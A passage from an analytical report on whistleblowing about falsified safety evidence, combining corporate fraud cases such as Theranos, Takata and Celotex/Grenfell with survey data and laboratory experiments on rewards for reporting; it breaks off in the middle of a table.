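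Theranos accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets and breaking his non-disclosure agreement. Its lawyers pressed him to name other whistleblowers, and he said the company hired private investigators to follow him. He and his family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Cheung once noticed a black car outside her new workplace, and a man got out of it as she left the building.

Shultz also faced pressure from his family. His grandfather, the former US secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the Theranos board and believed Holmes. His parents urged him to leave quietly because they feared her power and connections, according to Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*. He has called his family's rejection the hardest part. The models count retaliation mainly as lost earnings, so they would leave out most of the harm he suffered for reporting.

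The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees laboratories, inspected Theranos in late 2015. CMS described the inspection in a letter to the company as partly a "complaint survey", which means someone had complained. Theranos then voided two years of results from its Edison device. In 2016 CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred the company's owners and operators from running other laboratories for two years, according to RAPS. A jury convicted Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes of fraud in January 2022.

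### Daihatsu

In April 2023 a whistleblower told officials at Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, about irregularities in the company's crash tests, according to Top Gear Philippines. According to Toyota Motor Philippines, Daihatsu announced the problem on 28 April. It admitted to rigging side-collision tests for 88,000 cars made in Thailand and Malaysia, and a few weeks later disclosed another side-collision problem, in two hybrid models.

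An independent committee then reviewed the rest of Daihatsu's certification work. It found irregularities in 174 more items across 25 kinds of test, affecting 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). Some involved falsified results. Fortune (2023) reported that the oldest irregularity dated from 1989 and that irregularities became more common from 2014. Daihatsu stopped shipping every model it had in production. Toyota said it knew of no accidents connected with the tests.

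The Daihatsu whistleblower complained about one kind of crash test, and the committee found the other 174 irregularities. In Beri and Baker's sample of famous cases, nearly all the whistleblowers understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. Daihatsu is a counterexample, because a report about part of the wrongdoing was enough to expose the rest once somebody with access to all the files took it seriously.

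CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal* quotes Makoto Kaiami, who chaired the committee. He told reporters that those in charge of manufacturing sites were under so much pressure for good results that they could not report problems to their superiors. He also criticized senior managers for being too remote from their workers. If he is right, Daihatsu's leaders may have known much less than Ranbaxy's.

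The company responded quickly in 2023, which makes the previous 34 years harder to explain. Perhaps nobody complained in that time, or perhaps people did and their immediate bosses blocked the complaints. The whistleblower has stayed anonymous, so the case also provides no evidence about retaliation.

### Takata

Takata made airbags and the inflators that fill them with gas. According to the US Department of Justice, the company pleaded guilty to fraud and admitted that it gave carmakers false and manipulated inflator test data from 2000 to 2015.

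US prosecutors also charged three executives, Shinichi Tanaka, Hideo Nakajima and Tsuneo Chikaraishi. The indictment alleges that tests had shown by about 2000 that the inflators could rupture or otherwise fail to meet the carmakers' specifications, and that the three men altered the reports to hide this. They called removing or changing a bad result "XX-ing" the data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Takata agrees to plead guilty and pay $1 billion* (2017).

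In February 2004 Nakajima allegedly emailed Tanaka and others to say he was "manipulating" an inflator's test data. A June 2005 email said that they had no choice but to do so and needed to "cross the bridge together". The Los Angeles Times attributes this second email to Nakajima, and Carrier Management (2017) to Tanaka. Whoever wrote it seems to have understood that people who go along with a fraud have more to lose by reporting it later, as described in the last section.

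The airbags began to show repeated problems around 2008, and prosecutors say the executives then kept information about them from other carmakers. The three were suspended in 2015, Fortune (2017) reported, and prosecutors unsealed the charges in January 2017. Takata agreed to pay $1 billion, made up of $850 million for a carmakers' fund, $125 million for a fund for injured people, and a $25 million fine.

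The charges do not establish whether anyone at Takata objected or who first told an outsider, because prosecutors had to prove who took part and did not need to describe a colleague whose objections were overruled.

### Celotex and the Grenfell Tower fire

In June 2017, a fire spread through Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London. A public inquiry found that the flames spread so fast mainly because of the building's cladding panels, made by Arconic. The insulation behind the panels, much of it a Celotex foam board called RS5000, also contributed. The inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024) reconstructs from emails and testimony how Celotex came to sell RS5000 for tall buildings.

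In early 2013 Celotex estimated that it had missed the chance to sell 70,000 square metres of insulation in about half a year, because it had nothing suitable for buildings over 18 metres high. It assigned the problem to Jonathan Roper, who had joined from university in 2012 with a business management degree and no scientific training. Roper soon worked out that the market leader, Kingspan, was selling its K15 insulation for all kinds of tall buildings based on a single fire test. That test had used a cement board where most real buildings have a cladding panel.

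On 1 November 2013 Roper emailed his manager, Paul Evans, that one option was to accept that Celotex's product "realistically" should not go behind most cladding, because it would burn in a fire. He wrote that doing the right thing would mean re-educating the whole market and probably facing a lawsuit. Evans praised the summary and asked for slides. The email is the closest thing to an internal objection in the Celotex records, and Roper wrote it before the company had falsified anything.

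In the first test, on 14 February 2014, a full-scale mock wall failed when flames rose over the top after 26 minutes. For the second test, the team thickened most of the cladding panels from 8 to 12 millimetres. They also added boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, at the height of one set of temperature sensors and at the top of the wall. They covered these boards with thinner panels to keep the surface nearly even. The modified wall passed on 2 May.

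Celotex had therefore run a real fire test on a wall that nobody would build. Its published description of the wall left out the magnesium oxide, so a builder who followed the description exactly would have built something that Celotex had never tested.

Fairly senior people in the company knew about the boards. Roper listed them on slides for a management meeting in mid-May. He told the inquiry that Evans afterwards asked for another set "for general business use" that left out both the boards and the failed first test. The sales team received the sanitised account, and a sales manager who presented RS5000 to customers did not learn of the boards while he worked there.

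The panel concluded that Philip Clark, who ran the test at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), also knew about the boards and deliberately left them out of his report. Clark denied this. He had nothing obvious to gain, and the panel's explanation was that BRE had gradually grown too close to its clients. The boards were visible in a photograph in the report, but two BRE colleagues reviewed the report without asking about them. Celotex had asked Clark to remove the photograph. When it stayed in, Roper, Evans and a third Celotex colleague decided not to ask again, in case BRE corrected the description.

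Debbie Berger took over the product from Roper on 1 October 2014. He did not tell her about the boards at their handover meeting. In late October another colleague, Jamie Hayes, explained where the boards had been, and she wrote "WTF?" beside the diagram in her copy of the test report. She alerted nobody, and within weeks she was helping to maintain the deception. On 6 November she sent a certification body new wording for its certificate, which she later accepted was misleading. In March 2015 she sent the faulty test report to consultants and asked them to use it to assess other wall designs.

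Outsiders came close to uncovering the falsified test. In June 2014 the National House Building Council (NHBC), which insures most new British homes, suspected that Celotex had over-engineered the test wall, and by January 2015 Celotex knew that the NHBC would not accept the results. But the NHBC's inspectors did not know about the boards, and Celotex kept selling RS5000 to less sceptical customers.

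Celotex found the discrepancy in its own review after the fire, and says its current management had not known about it. It withdrew the test in January 2018. According to Inside Housing, an expert report to the inquiry revealed the magnesium oxide boards later that year. Roper admitted to the inquiry that he had acted dishonestly. Before he did so, but years after the fire, the attorney-general had promised witnesses that prosecutors in England would not use their evidence against them. The panel called Roper exceptionally candid, and the promise may well have helped, as the model of implicated witnesses would predict.

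### How long each stage took

The table gives the earliest dates that the records support. A dash means that there is no interval to measure.

| Company | False evidence began | First known internal objection | First known external report | Interval | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranbaxy | By April 2003 | About September 2004 | 15 August 2005 | About 11 months | Guilty plea, May 2013 |
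| Theranos | By early 2014 | By 11 April 2014 | 2014 | Under a year | Certificate revoked, 2016 |
| Daihatsu | 1989 | April 2023 | None known | – | Public admission, 28 April 2023 |
| Takata | 2000 | Unclear | Unclear | – | Charges unsealed, January 2017 |
| Celotex | May 2014 | None known after the test | None known | – | Test withdrawn, January 2018 |

In the two cases with both kinds of report, the employee moved from one to the other within about a year. Most of the delay came at other stages. Daihatsu's earliest false results came 34 years before the first known objection. At Ranbaxy, about ten years passed between the earliest conduct in the civil claims and the guilty plea. If Thakur had been braver or better paid, he could have saved at most one or two of those years, because the FDA had his information for nearly eight years before the guilty plea. Rewards and protections for insiders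 would therefore have done little for Ranbaxy's patients unless the agency had also acted faster.

The timing fits the models' prediction that reports cluster around departures. Thakur wrote to the FDA four months after leaving, and Shultz quit in the same year that he wrote to New York. But two cases are weak evidence. Thakur may have left because his internal complaint had failed, and that failure, more than leaving, may also be why he reported.

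### Why people waited or stayed silent

Commercial deadlines drove much of the falsification at Ranbaxy. Under US rules, the first company to successfully challenge a drug's patent gets six months as the only generic seller and can charge up to 80% of the brand-name price. Once other companies enter, the price falls to about 5% of the brand-name price. Former employees told Eban that Ranbaxy sometimes filed sooner by skipping the medium-sized test batches that the FDA required and presenting data from much smaller ones instead.

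Kingspan began selling a new version of its K15 insulation in 2006, years before it had finished testing how the material burned. By the time the bad results arrived, anyone who objected was in effect asking the company to stop selling a product it relied on, which is a much bigger request than asking it to postpone a launch.

One employee who worked on Kingspan's fire tests, Ivor Meredith, did object. In January 2008 he wrote that a wall with the new K15 had turned into a "raging inferno", and he told his two managers that the material behaved very differently from the old version. Both said later that his report had worried them, but neither considered suspending sales. Three more walls failed that spring and summer. When a sister company asked why its own test walls had kept burning, Meredith helped the two managers write a carefully worded reply. The panel found that he and one of the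 managers, Philip Heath, knew their answers were designed to mislead.

Within six months, Meredith was both an objector and an accomplice. Before July 2008 he could have reported what his managers were hiding, but after that he would also have had to report himself. The signatures in the last section's model have the same effect.

Junior staff also tend to assume that someone more senior knows and has decided the matter. At Celotex, senior people did know. Roper checked everything with Evans, and the management group had slides that listed the boards. Lawyers at the parent company, Saint-Gobain, reviewed the marketing documents, though there is no sign that they knew about the boards. A new graduate could have told himself that better-qualified people had approved the plan. He would also have had much less reason to report it internally if his bosses already knew.

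So many people at Ranbaxy knew about the falsified data that Eban calls it an open secret, and Shultz used the same phrase about Theranos. In the volunteer's dilemma, a large group stays silent because each person expects another to report. These cases suggest a gloomier reason: employees stay silent because an open secret looks to them like settled policy. Thakur's account fits this, since the people he questioned seem to have talked quite freely once a senior executive asked.

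Managers usually answered a complaint with an explanation that might have been true, and seldom rejected it outright. Theranos's vice-president pointed to later tests. Kingspan's managers told the inquiry that the fire test covers a whole wall, so some other component could have been to blame. In July 2006 Colin Southgate, a sales representative at Arconic, wrote to senior colleagues that the company was giving customers fire certificates that did not apply to the products they were buying. He received a reply the next day saying that Arconic had ordered tests on two other products. The company appears not to have ordered any on the panel that fuelled the Grenfell fire almost 11 years later.

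A reply like that is an effective way to bury a report, even if nobody intends it, because it gives the employee an answer and a reason to wait for results. After a few months, going outside the company usually seems less urgent, even though the product is no safer.

Legal threats can deter insiders who are otherwise ready to report. Theranos could not undo Shultz's complaint, but anyone else in the laboratory who was thinking of following him would have seen his legal bills as a warning. A threat can also work when the law behind it is doubtful. Three Arconic employees refused to testify to the Grenfell inquiry, citing a French statute that restricts giving commercial information to foreign proceedings. The French government had said it did not think the statute applied, but it could not promise immunity, and a breach can carry up to six months in prison. One of the three was Claude Wehrle,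 whom the inquiry panel considered by far the most important of the missing witnesses.

### How far the records can be trusted

All five cases are unusual because they became known. The photograph of the magnesium oxide boards was in BRE's report from August 2014, and Celotex sent a draft containing it to the sceptical National House Building Council. Yet nobody outside the company seems to have grasped what it showed until after the Grenfell Tower fire. Without the fire, the boards might well still be a secret. Other companies have presumably falsified safety data without being exposed, and nobody can count them. So we cannot learn from these cases how often insiders report, or whether a reward would have changed Berger's mind.

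Thakur's case also reveals little about the effect of rewards, even though he received $48.6 million. Several other former Ranbaxy executives spoke to investigators, apparently without filing suits of their own. Measuring the effect of the money would require knowing how many insiders would have come forward without the law that entitled him to a reward.

The testimony has problems too, because witnesses speak years later, often with a lawyer's advice and something to lose. Evans repeatedly told the inquiry that he could not remember key discussions. He insisted that he had not known about the boards until 2017, then accepted that he had known by mid-May 2014. Clark denied conversations that Roper and Hayes both remembered. The panel could check some of this because Clark's head camera had recorded him during the tests talking about "changing two things at the same time", but most disputes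 about who knew what will not have such a recording.

Thakur's story has a similar unresolved gap. He says that Ranbaxy's directors heard the findings, sent the company secretary out of the room and later had the minutes destroyed. Business Standard's *Ranbaxy* reports that, according to the company's official filings, the closed-door board meeting never took place. The two accounts are compatible, since directors who had the minutes destroyed would be unlikely to list the meeting in a filing. But Thakur stood to gain from a damning story, whereas Roper's most important evidence was against himself.

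Emails and notes from the time deserve more weight than either man's memory, and the best evidence in these cases comes from them. Kumar's message to Tempest, Southgate's warning and the Takata emails all predate the legal proceedings. They show what people knew much better than why they acted as they did. For example, Berger's note proves that she was shocked in October 2014, but it doesn't explain why she then said nothing.

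## Surveys and interviews with people who saw wrongdoing

Unlike case histories, surveys reach ordinary employees who saw something wrong and did nothing about it. But surveys rely on people's accounts of their own conduct, and very little of the wrongdoing those people describe involves safety evidence.

### How many report, and to whom

The best-documented figures come from *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), a report by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, including whistleblowers. The report compares two random-sample surveys of federal staff. In 1992, 13,432 of the 20,851 employees the Board contacted responded (64%), and in 2010 about 42,000 of 71,970 did (58%).

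The Board asked respondents whether, in the last 12 months, they had "personally observe[d] or obtain[ed] direct evidence of" illegal or wasteful activities involving their agency, and told them not to count rumours. The share who said yes was 17.7% in 1992 and 11.1% in 2010. Of those, 40% in 1992 and 35% in 2010 said they had not reported what they saw.

The other 65% of witnesses in 2010 reported what they saw, but the Board counted telling a friend or colleague as reporting. A co-worker was told by 36% of witnesses, an immediate supervisor by 33% and a higher supervisor by 20%. Only 5% told their agency's inspector general (its internal investigator), and 0.6% told the news media. Witnesses could choose more than one answer, so the share who told anyone with the power to act could be as low as 33%.

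The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024) gives the US results of the newest Global Business Ethics Survey, which covers private companies. In the US, 2,845 employees answered between August 2022 and January 2023. The Initiative is a non-profit, and the consulting firm Deloitte paid for the report. The Initiative recruits respondents from online panels and publishes a margin of error but no response rate.

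Two other large surveys are useful for comparison. *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved* (Kemp) reports a May 2024 Gallup poll of US employees. The Institute of Business Ethics (IBE, 2024) surveyed employees in 16 countries.

| Survey | Sample | Saw wrongdoing in the past year | Witnesses who reported it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | About 42,000 US federal employees | 11% | 65%, including to friends and colleagues |
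| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2022–23 | 2,845 US company employees | 46% | 64% |
| Kemp, 2024 | 21,543 US employees | 23% | 43% |
| IBE, 2024 | Over 12,000 employees in 16 countries | 25% | 64% |

The third column varies so much partly because the researchers asked in different ways. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative goes through a list of specific kinds of misconduct, including favouritism in hiring and breaches of internet policy, which reminds people of things they would otherwise forget. *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023), the global edition of its survey, listed 26 kinds, and in the median country 65% of employees had seen at least one.

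Most of this evidence has little to do with false test results. In the 2010 federal survey, only 4.6% of witnesses said the most serious thing they saw was a danger to public health or safety. That is perhaps 200 people out of 42,000 respondents, and few of them can have seen fabricated data. The reporting rates in the table are therefore rates for waste and favouritism, and the rate for a forged crash test could be very different.

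The surveys agree more on where people report wrongdoing. Half of those who reported it in Gallup's poll went to their manager first, and hardly anyone in the federal survey went outside the government. But in Beri and Baker's sample of famous whistleblowers, half made their first report externally. Those cases are famous partly because someone reported externally, so the surveys are a better guide to what an ordinary insider does.

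Trends are harder to trust. According to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, the share of US witnesses who reported misconduct fell from 75% in 2017 to 64% in 2023. Reporting fell more steeply for some relevant kinds of misconduct, by 39% for lying to customers, vendors or the public, 35% for falsified financial information and 25% for health and safety violations. But the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) originally put the overall 2017 rate at 69%. If the choice of sample and method can change one year's figure by six points, it could also account for about half of the overall decline.

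### What happened to those who reported

Of the federal employees who reported wrongdoing in 2010, 42.5% said that others had identified them as the source. About 36% of those identified said they had then suffered a reprisal or a threat of one, almost the same share as in 1992. If nobody suffered either without being identified, the share among everyone who reported was only about 15%.

The business surveys give much higher figures. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that 49% of US employees who reported misconduct perceived retaliation, and IBE found the same percentage in its US sample. Much of the difference is probably due to how retaliation is defined. The most common form in the Initiative's survey was being ignored by other employees, and IBE counts any "personal disadvantage". Yet 69% of the Americans who reported in IBE's survey were satisfied with the outcome. At least 18%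 were therefore satisfied even though they felt they had suffered for reporting, which suggests that some of the retaliation was fairly mild.

Surveys of current staff miss most people who suffer severe retaliation. About 9% of the federal employees who described a reprisal in 2010 said their agency had fired them. The Board found this odd, since the survey could only have reached them if they had got their job back or found another federal job. The surveys therefore understate dismissals, while samples of famous whistleblowers probably overstate them. Estimates of *r*, the chance of retaliation in the basic inequality, range from 15% to 67%, depending on the sample and what counts as retaliation.

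A fall in retaliation is not necessarily good news either, because the rate among those who report will drop if the people in greatest danger stop reporting, even if managers behave no better. In the Initiative's US survey, perceived retaliation fell from 66% to 49% between 2020 and 2023, while reporting fell from 71% to 64%. Employees who worked "on the road", for example at clients' sites, reported the most (78%) and suffered the most retaliation (74%).

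A single dismissal can also frighten a whole department, because colleagues learn from what they see happen to others. In the Board's 2016 survey, 14.3% of federal employees perceived reprisals for whistleblowing, up from 8.1% in 2010, according to the Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination*.

### Fear and futility

People who stay silent about wrongdoing usually say either that they fear retaliation or that they think nothing would be done. These reasons call for different remedies. Legal protection makes reporting less risky, but it does nothing to persuade an employee who thinks her report would be ignored.

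In surveys that offered both answers, witnesses who stayed silent cited expecting no action about as often as fearing retaliation. Gallup found that 22% of silent witnesses expected no action and 20% feared retaliation. In IBE's international sample, 34% expected no corrective action and 34% feared for their jobs. In its US sample, more feared for their jobs (43%) than expected no corrective action (35%).

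The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024) reports that 62% of employees saw at least one risk of personal harm in reporting, and that 24% doubted their report would stay confidential. But its published list of reasons consists almost entirely of harms and omits "nothing would be done", so the survey can't show how many employees thought reporting would be futile.

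The Merit Systems Protection Board concluded the opposite, saying that whether the agency would act "mattered more than any fear of an unpleasant consequence". In 2010 it asked all its respondents to imagine seeing wrongdoing the next day and to say how much each of 21 considerations would affect their decision whether to report it. For 54%, the belief that nothing would be done would matter to at least some extent, compared with 37% for suspension, demotion or dismissal and 39% for some other kind of retaliation.

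This comparison understates fear of penalties. The Board listed dismissal, appraisals, promotion, awards, training and several other penalties as separate items, so employees' worries could be divided among many of them. The share who worried about at least one penalty must be higher than the share for any single item, and may well exceed 54%.

The Board also asked how important various things would be in encouraging a report, but one of the published figures looks like a misprint. 90% said it was important that something would be done, and only 62% said the same of protection from reprisal. However, the published answers on protection add up to 77%, while those for the other items add up to about 100%. The error is probably in the 2.5% listed as calling protection "somewhat important". If the true figure is about 25%, then roughly 85% thought protection important, and most of the gap disappears.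 Slightly more people rated protection "very important" (59%) than gave that rating to something being done (57%).

So neither reason clearly dominates. They are also hard to separate, because a manager who ignores a complaint is often the one who would punish it. Gallup found that 9% of witnesses who stayed silent had reported something before and had a bad experience, which could have taught them to expect either inaction or punishment.

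Sufficient proof was the most common worry on the Board's list, ahead of fear and futility. 74% of respondents said it would affect their decision to report, and 58% would worry that the matter was not serious enough. These worries probably deter more witnesses to misleading evidence than to fabrication, because fabrication is easier to prove. As in the volunteer's dilemma, 34% would be influenced by a belief that someone else had already reported.

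Money came last among the things respondents said would encourage them to report. Only 16% called a cash award important, fewer than half as many as wanted recognition from management. This is weak evidence against rewards, because it is embarrassing to admit that one would need to be paid to report a danger. The respondents were also thinking about an "illegal or wasteful activity" in general, and reporting one would not end most of their careers. Someone who expects to lose $1.5 million by reporting might answer differently.

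### Beliefs that nobody tests

In 2011, James Detert and Amy Edmondson proposed an explanation for why employees fear speaking up when most have never seen anyone punished for it. They interviewed staff at a large technology company, then ran several surveys, and found that people carry general beliefs about when it is unsafe to speak to a superior, which they called "implicit voice theories". An employee typically picks up these beliefs from earlier jobs, school or family, and applies them to a boss she hardly knows.

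Detert and Edmondson described five:

- The boss feels personally attached to the way things are, and will hear a suggestion as criticism.
- One should not speak up without solid data or a solution.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages one's career.

These beliefs helped predict silence even after the researchers allowed for other influences, such as how open people thought their manager was. That would explain why a manager who sincerely says his door is always open may still not hear about problems.

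The beliefs last because people who stay silent never test them. Suppose a new tester believes that she needs proof before she can question a result. She says nothing about a strange table, nothing bad happens to her, and she concludes that she was right to be careful. She never finds out that her manager would have welcomed the question. The second belief in the list is especially harmful where safety evidence is misleading, because a tester often can't get solid data without first asking a colleague for the missing files.

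However, Detert and Edmondson studied speaking up in general, including suggestions for improvement, and not only reports of wrongdoing. Some of the beliefs may also be accurate, and training can correct only false ones. For example, the Board's figures support a federal employee's belief that reporting is dangerous, at least if people find out who she is. In the 2010 survey, 74% of employees who said their agency had taught them their rights thought the protections were adequate, compared with 14% of those who said it hadn't. The training may account for some of that gap by reassuring employees, but people who already trust their agency are also more likely to remember its training favorably.

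### Interviews with drug-company whistleblowers

Surveys provide little information about people who go to court. Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello interviewed people whose qui tam suits against drug companies had ended in settlements for a 2010 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most of the insiders among them had first tried to fix the problem inside the company by talking to superiors or filing a complaint.

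The whistleblowers said they were motivated by personal integrity, public health and a wish to see justice done. Some also wanted to protect themselves, because they feared blame for conduct they had taken part in or knew about. This fear complicates the model in which each signature on an unsound document makes a late report less attractive, because for some people the growing risk of blame seems to have been a reason to report before they were blamed.

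None of them said that the reward had motivated them to sue, and many had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work. But all of them had filed the kind of suit that pays a reward, and people who have received one have good reason to play down its influence. They described damaged careers, money trouble, stress-related illness, and strain on their families. Most thought that what they received was small compared with the time and the harm. Their cases had succeeded, and whistleblowers whose suits failed would have suffered many of the same harms and received nothing.

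Most of the suits were about how companies marketed and priced their drugs, so even this group's experience has limited relevance to falsified trials. The experience of scientists is more relevant.

### Scientists who saw fabricated data

Researchers have surveyed scientists about the kinds of fabrication and alteration that make safety evidence false. Daniele Fanelli's 2009 meta-analysis of such surveys found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, while about 14% said they knew of a colleague who had falsified data. Both figures can be right, because several people may know about the same forger. But people probably also judge a colleague more harshly than themselves for deleting a data point.

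In 2008, Sandra Titus, James Wells and Lawrence Rhoades reported a survey of more than 2,000 US researchers with federal health funding. They asked about suspected misconduct in the researchers' own departments over three years, and excluded incidents whose descriptions did not fit the federal definition of misconduct. That left about three incidents per 100 researchers a year, well over a third of which had apparently never reached any official at the institution.

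This reporting rate is probably the most relevant one available for fabricated evidence, and it looks similar to the rates for ordinary workplace misconduct. It is a little surprising that scientists don't report more often, since they have formal complaint procedures and know what a forged result means. But an accusation can end a colleague's career, and a junior researcher may depend on the person she would have to accuse.

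A Dutch survey published in 2022 by Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues found higher rates of admitted misconduct. About 4% of researchers had fabricated data in the previous three years, and a similar share had falsified them. To make honest answers safer, the team used a method called randomised response. In a simple version, each person privately rolls a die, says yes on a one, says no on a six, and otherwise tells the truth. Nobody can then treat a single yes as a confession, but researchers can still estimate the true rate from the total. If 20% say yes, about 16.7% did so because they rolled a one. The remaining 3.3% came from the two-thirds who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 5%.

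Surveys of witnesses could use the same method. It is awkward to admit to seeing a falsified test and telling nobody, especially on an employer's questionnaire, so ordinary surveys may well undercount the witnesses who stayed silent.

### Intentions and actions

Because real witnesses are hard to find, many studies ask people what they would do if they saw wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, totaling 18,781 people, to see whether such answers are a good substitute for data on actual reporting. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. Workplace characteristics seemed to predict retaliation best.

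The simplest explanation for why attitudes predict intentions better than actual reporting is that stating an intention has no consequences. People filling in a questionnaire can answer according to their values, while a real witness may also have to consider a mortgage, incomplete evidence and a boss she likes. Measurement may also explain part of the gap. Researchers often collect attitudes and intentions on the same form, where people try to be consistent, and a rating on a seven-point scale can follow an attitude more closely than a yes-or-no record of whether someone reported.

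The researchers were surprised to find that people who were closer to the wrongdoer were more willing to report. The federal survey suggests the opposite. In 2010, 62% said they would be likely to blow the whistle on their own supervisor, 68% on a co-worker in their group and 79% on a contractor. Closeness probably combines several factors, since someone who works beside a wrongdoer has better evidence but also more to lose.

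Surveys of real witnesses give some clues about what predicts reporting. In Gallup's poll, 55% of leaders and managers who knew of unethical behaviour reported it, against 39% of other employees. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that witnesses were 172% more likely to report where the company had a fairly well-developed ethics programme than where it had an underdeveloped one, but only 54% more likely where the ethical culture was strong. However, the Initiative rated each programme by what the employee knew and felt about it, and an employee who has used the reporting line knows that it exists. Some of the 172% difference could therefore arise because reporting made employees aware of the programme.

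The gap between the share of employees who say they would report misconduct and the share of witnesses who do is also smaller than it looks, because witnesses are not typical employees. EY quotes a 2024 report by Ethisphere, a company that assesses corporate ethics programmes, in which 93% of employees said they would report misconduct but only 50% of direct witnesses had done so. In the Initiative's US survey, 87% of people in weak ethical cultures had seen misconduct, compared with 18% in strong ones, so most witnesses come from the places where reporting is hardest.

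Suppose half of all employees work in companies with strong cultures, where 95% would report wrongdoing if they saw it, and half work in companies with weak cultures, where 45% would. A survey of all employees would find that 70% say they would report. A survey of witnesses might find that only 54% did, because most witnesses work in the weak cultures, even if everyone had predicted their own behavior correctly.

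In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) argues that there is no empirical support for the often-repeated complaint that intentions to report wrongdoing poorly predict actual reporting. That seems too generous to intentions, since the 2005 meta-analysis found weaker correlations with actual reporting than with intentions. But almost all the evidence on real whistleblowers is also flawed, because researchers question them afterwards. A person who reported and lost her job may remember her motives as purer than they were, and a person who kept quiet may remember the matter as trivial.

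Researchers could address this problem by questioning people before they see any wrongdoing. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) knew of no study that had done so when they wrote *Whistleblowing Paradigms*. One obstacle is that the study would have to be large. At the 2010 rates for federal employees, following 10,000 employees for a year would produce about 1,100 witnesses, and only about 50 of them would name a danger to public health or safety as the worst thing they saw.

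## Laboratory and survey experiments

Researchers who can't find enough witnesses to real wrongdoing can study whistleblowing with a laboratory game. Students sit at separate computers and play for real money. The program makes one of them a manager, who can earn more by breaking a rule at other players' expense. Another player, the employee, learns what the manager did and can report it, usually at a small cost to herself. A report leads to a penalty for the manager or to an investigation that may end in one.

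The experimenters randomly assign people to several versions of the game. If employees report more often in the version with a reward, the cause must be either the reward or chance, because nothing else differs. The experimenters set the reward *R* and the loss *L* in the basic inequality, so they can learn something about *m*, the value people put on preventing harm, from those who report at a loss.

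### Rewards and public approval

For *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) recruited 471 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each session had six members of the public and several firms, each with a manager and two employees. The researchers first had the members of each firm do puzzles for shared pay so that they would feel some loyalty to each other.

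Employees then solved sums to build up a fund for the firm to share. The manager could double the fund either by solving harder problems or by "breaking the law", which cost each member of the public $1. If an employee reported a lawbreaking manager, the employee paid $2.50 and the manager lost $7, but the public got nothing back.

The researchers varied three things:

- In some sessions a reporter received $5, so she made $2.50 overall.
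- In some, each member of the public could send her a smiling, neutral or frowning face.
- In some, the public knew that lawbreaking cost them money, while in others they knew only that managers could break the law.

Only 8% of managers broke the law, so waiting for real offences would have produced almost no data. The researchers asked every employee in advance whether she would report her manager if he broke the law, and her answer was binding. People may decide more calmly this way than they would just after seeing an offence. Butler and colleagues cite a 2011 review by Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness, who found no case in which an effect measured this way disappeared when people responded to real events. That finding gives more confidence in the measured difference between two versions of a game than in the measured share of people who would report in either.

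| Employees willing to report | Public unaware of the harm | Public aware of the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward, no faces | 19% | 23% |
| Reward, no faces | 59% | 21% |
| No reward, faces | 9% | 18% |
| Reward and faces | 40% | 57% |

Across all versions, 17% of employees were willing to report without a reward and 46% with one. The reward added an average of 36 percentage points when the public was unaware of the harm and 21 points when it was aware. The individual figures in the table are imprecise because each is based on 20 to 34 employees.

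More than half of the employees who could profit by reporting still did not. They gave up $2.50 rather than inform on a manager they had worked with for less than an hour. They had no job to lose, so unless they misunderstood the game, *m* must have been negative for them. Employees who had gained more from their teammates' work on the puzzles were less willing to report.

The prospect of faces lowered reporting by about 15 points when the public was unaware of the harm and raised it by about 16 when the public was aware. All of that increase came from employees who would also receive a reward. Among employees who would not, reporting was slightly lower with faces than without.

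Employees seem to have misjudged the public. When the public was unaware of the harm, the prospect of receiving a smile or frown discouraged employees from reporting, yet 72% of the public sent a smile to unpaid reporters and 78% to paid ones. When people knew they had lost money, only 39% sent a smile to unpaid reporters and 63% to paid ones. Butler and colleagues suggest that some of these people blamed the reporter as a member of the guilty firm, or used the faces to show how they felt about the whole game. Hardly anyone frowned, and nobody frowned at a reporter who had taken a reward. The employees' fear of disapproval seems similar to the untested beliefs about bosses that Detert and Edmondson described.

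The effect of the prospect of judgement may also depend on participants' politics. In a November 2017 draft of *Motivating Whistleblowers*, only left-leaning students responded to it, and a repeat of the experiment at a more right-leaning university confirmed the pattern. The published article omits this result from its main text, so it deserves less weight.

An insider who knows of false safety evidence usually has to decide whether to report it while the public is unaware of the danger. In that situation, students in the game reported most often when they were both rewarded and shielded from public judgement. However, their reports didn't tell the public that they had been harmed, whereas exposing a forged crash test does tell drivers this. The insider may therefore expect more gratitude than the students did.

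### Fines and duties to report

Governments can also punish people for staying silent, or simply tell them to speak. *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) compared both policies to rewards, using 505 participants at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. The *Journal of Business Economics* has since published the study (University of Mainz, 2025).

Participants played in groups of five, each starting with 100 points. One player could switch to an unequal split that gave himself and a second player 120 points each, cut a third player to 60, and left the other two at 100. One of the two unaffected players acted as the authority. She did not see what had happened, but she could take points from the wrongdoer if someone reported him. A report cost six points, or 30 cents.

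The table shows how many players were willing to report, depending on how the unequal split had affected them.

| Policy | All | Gained from it | Unaffected | Lost from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
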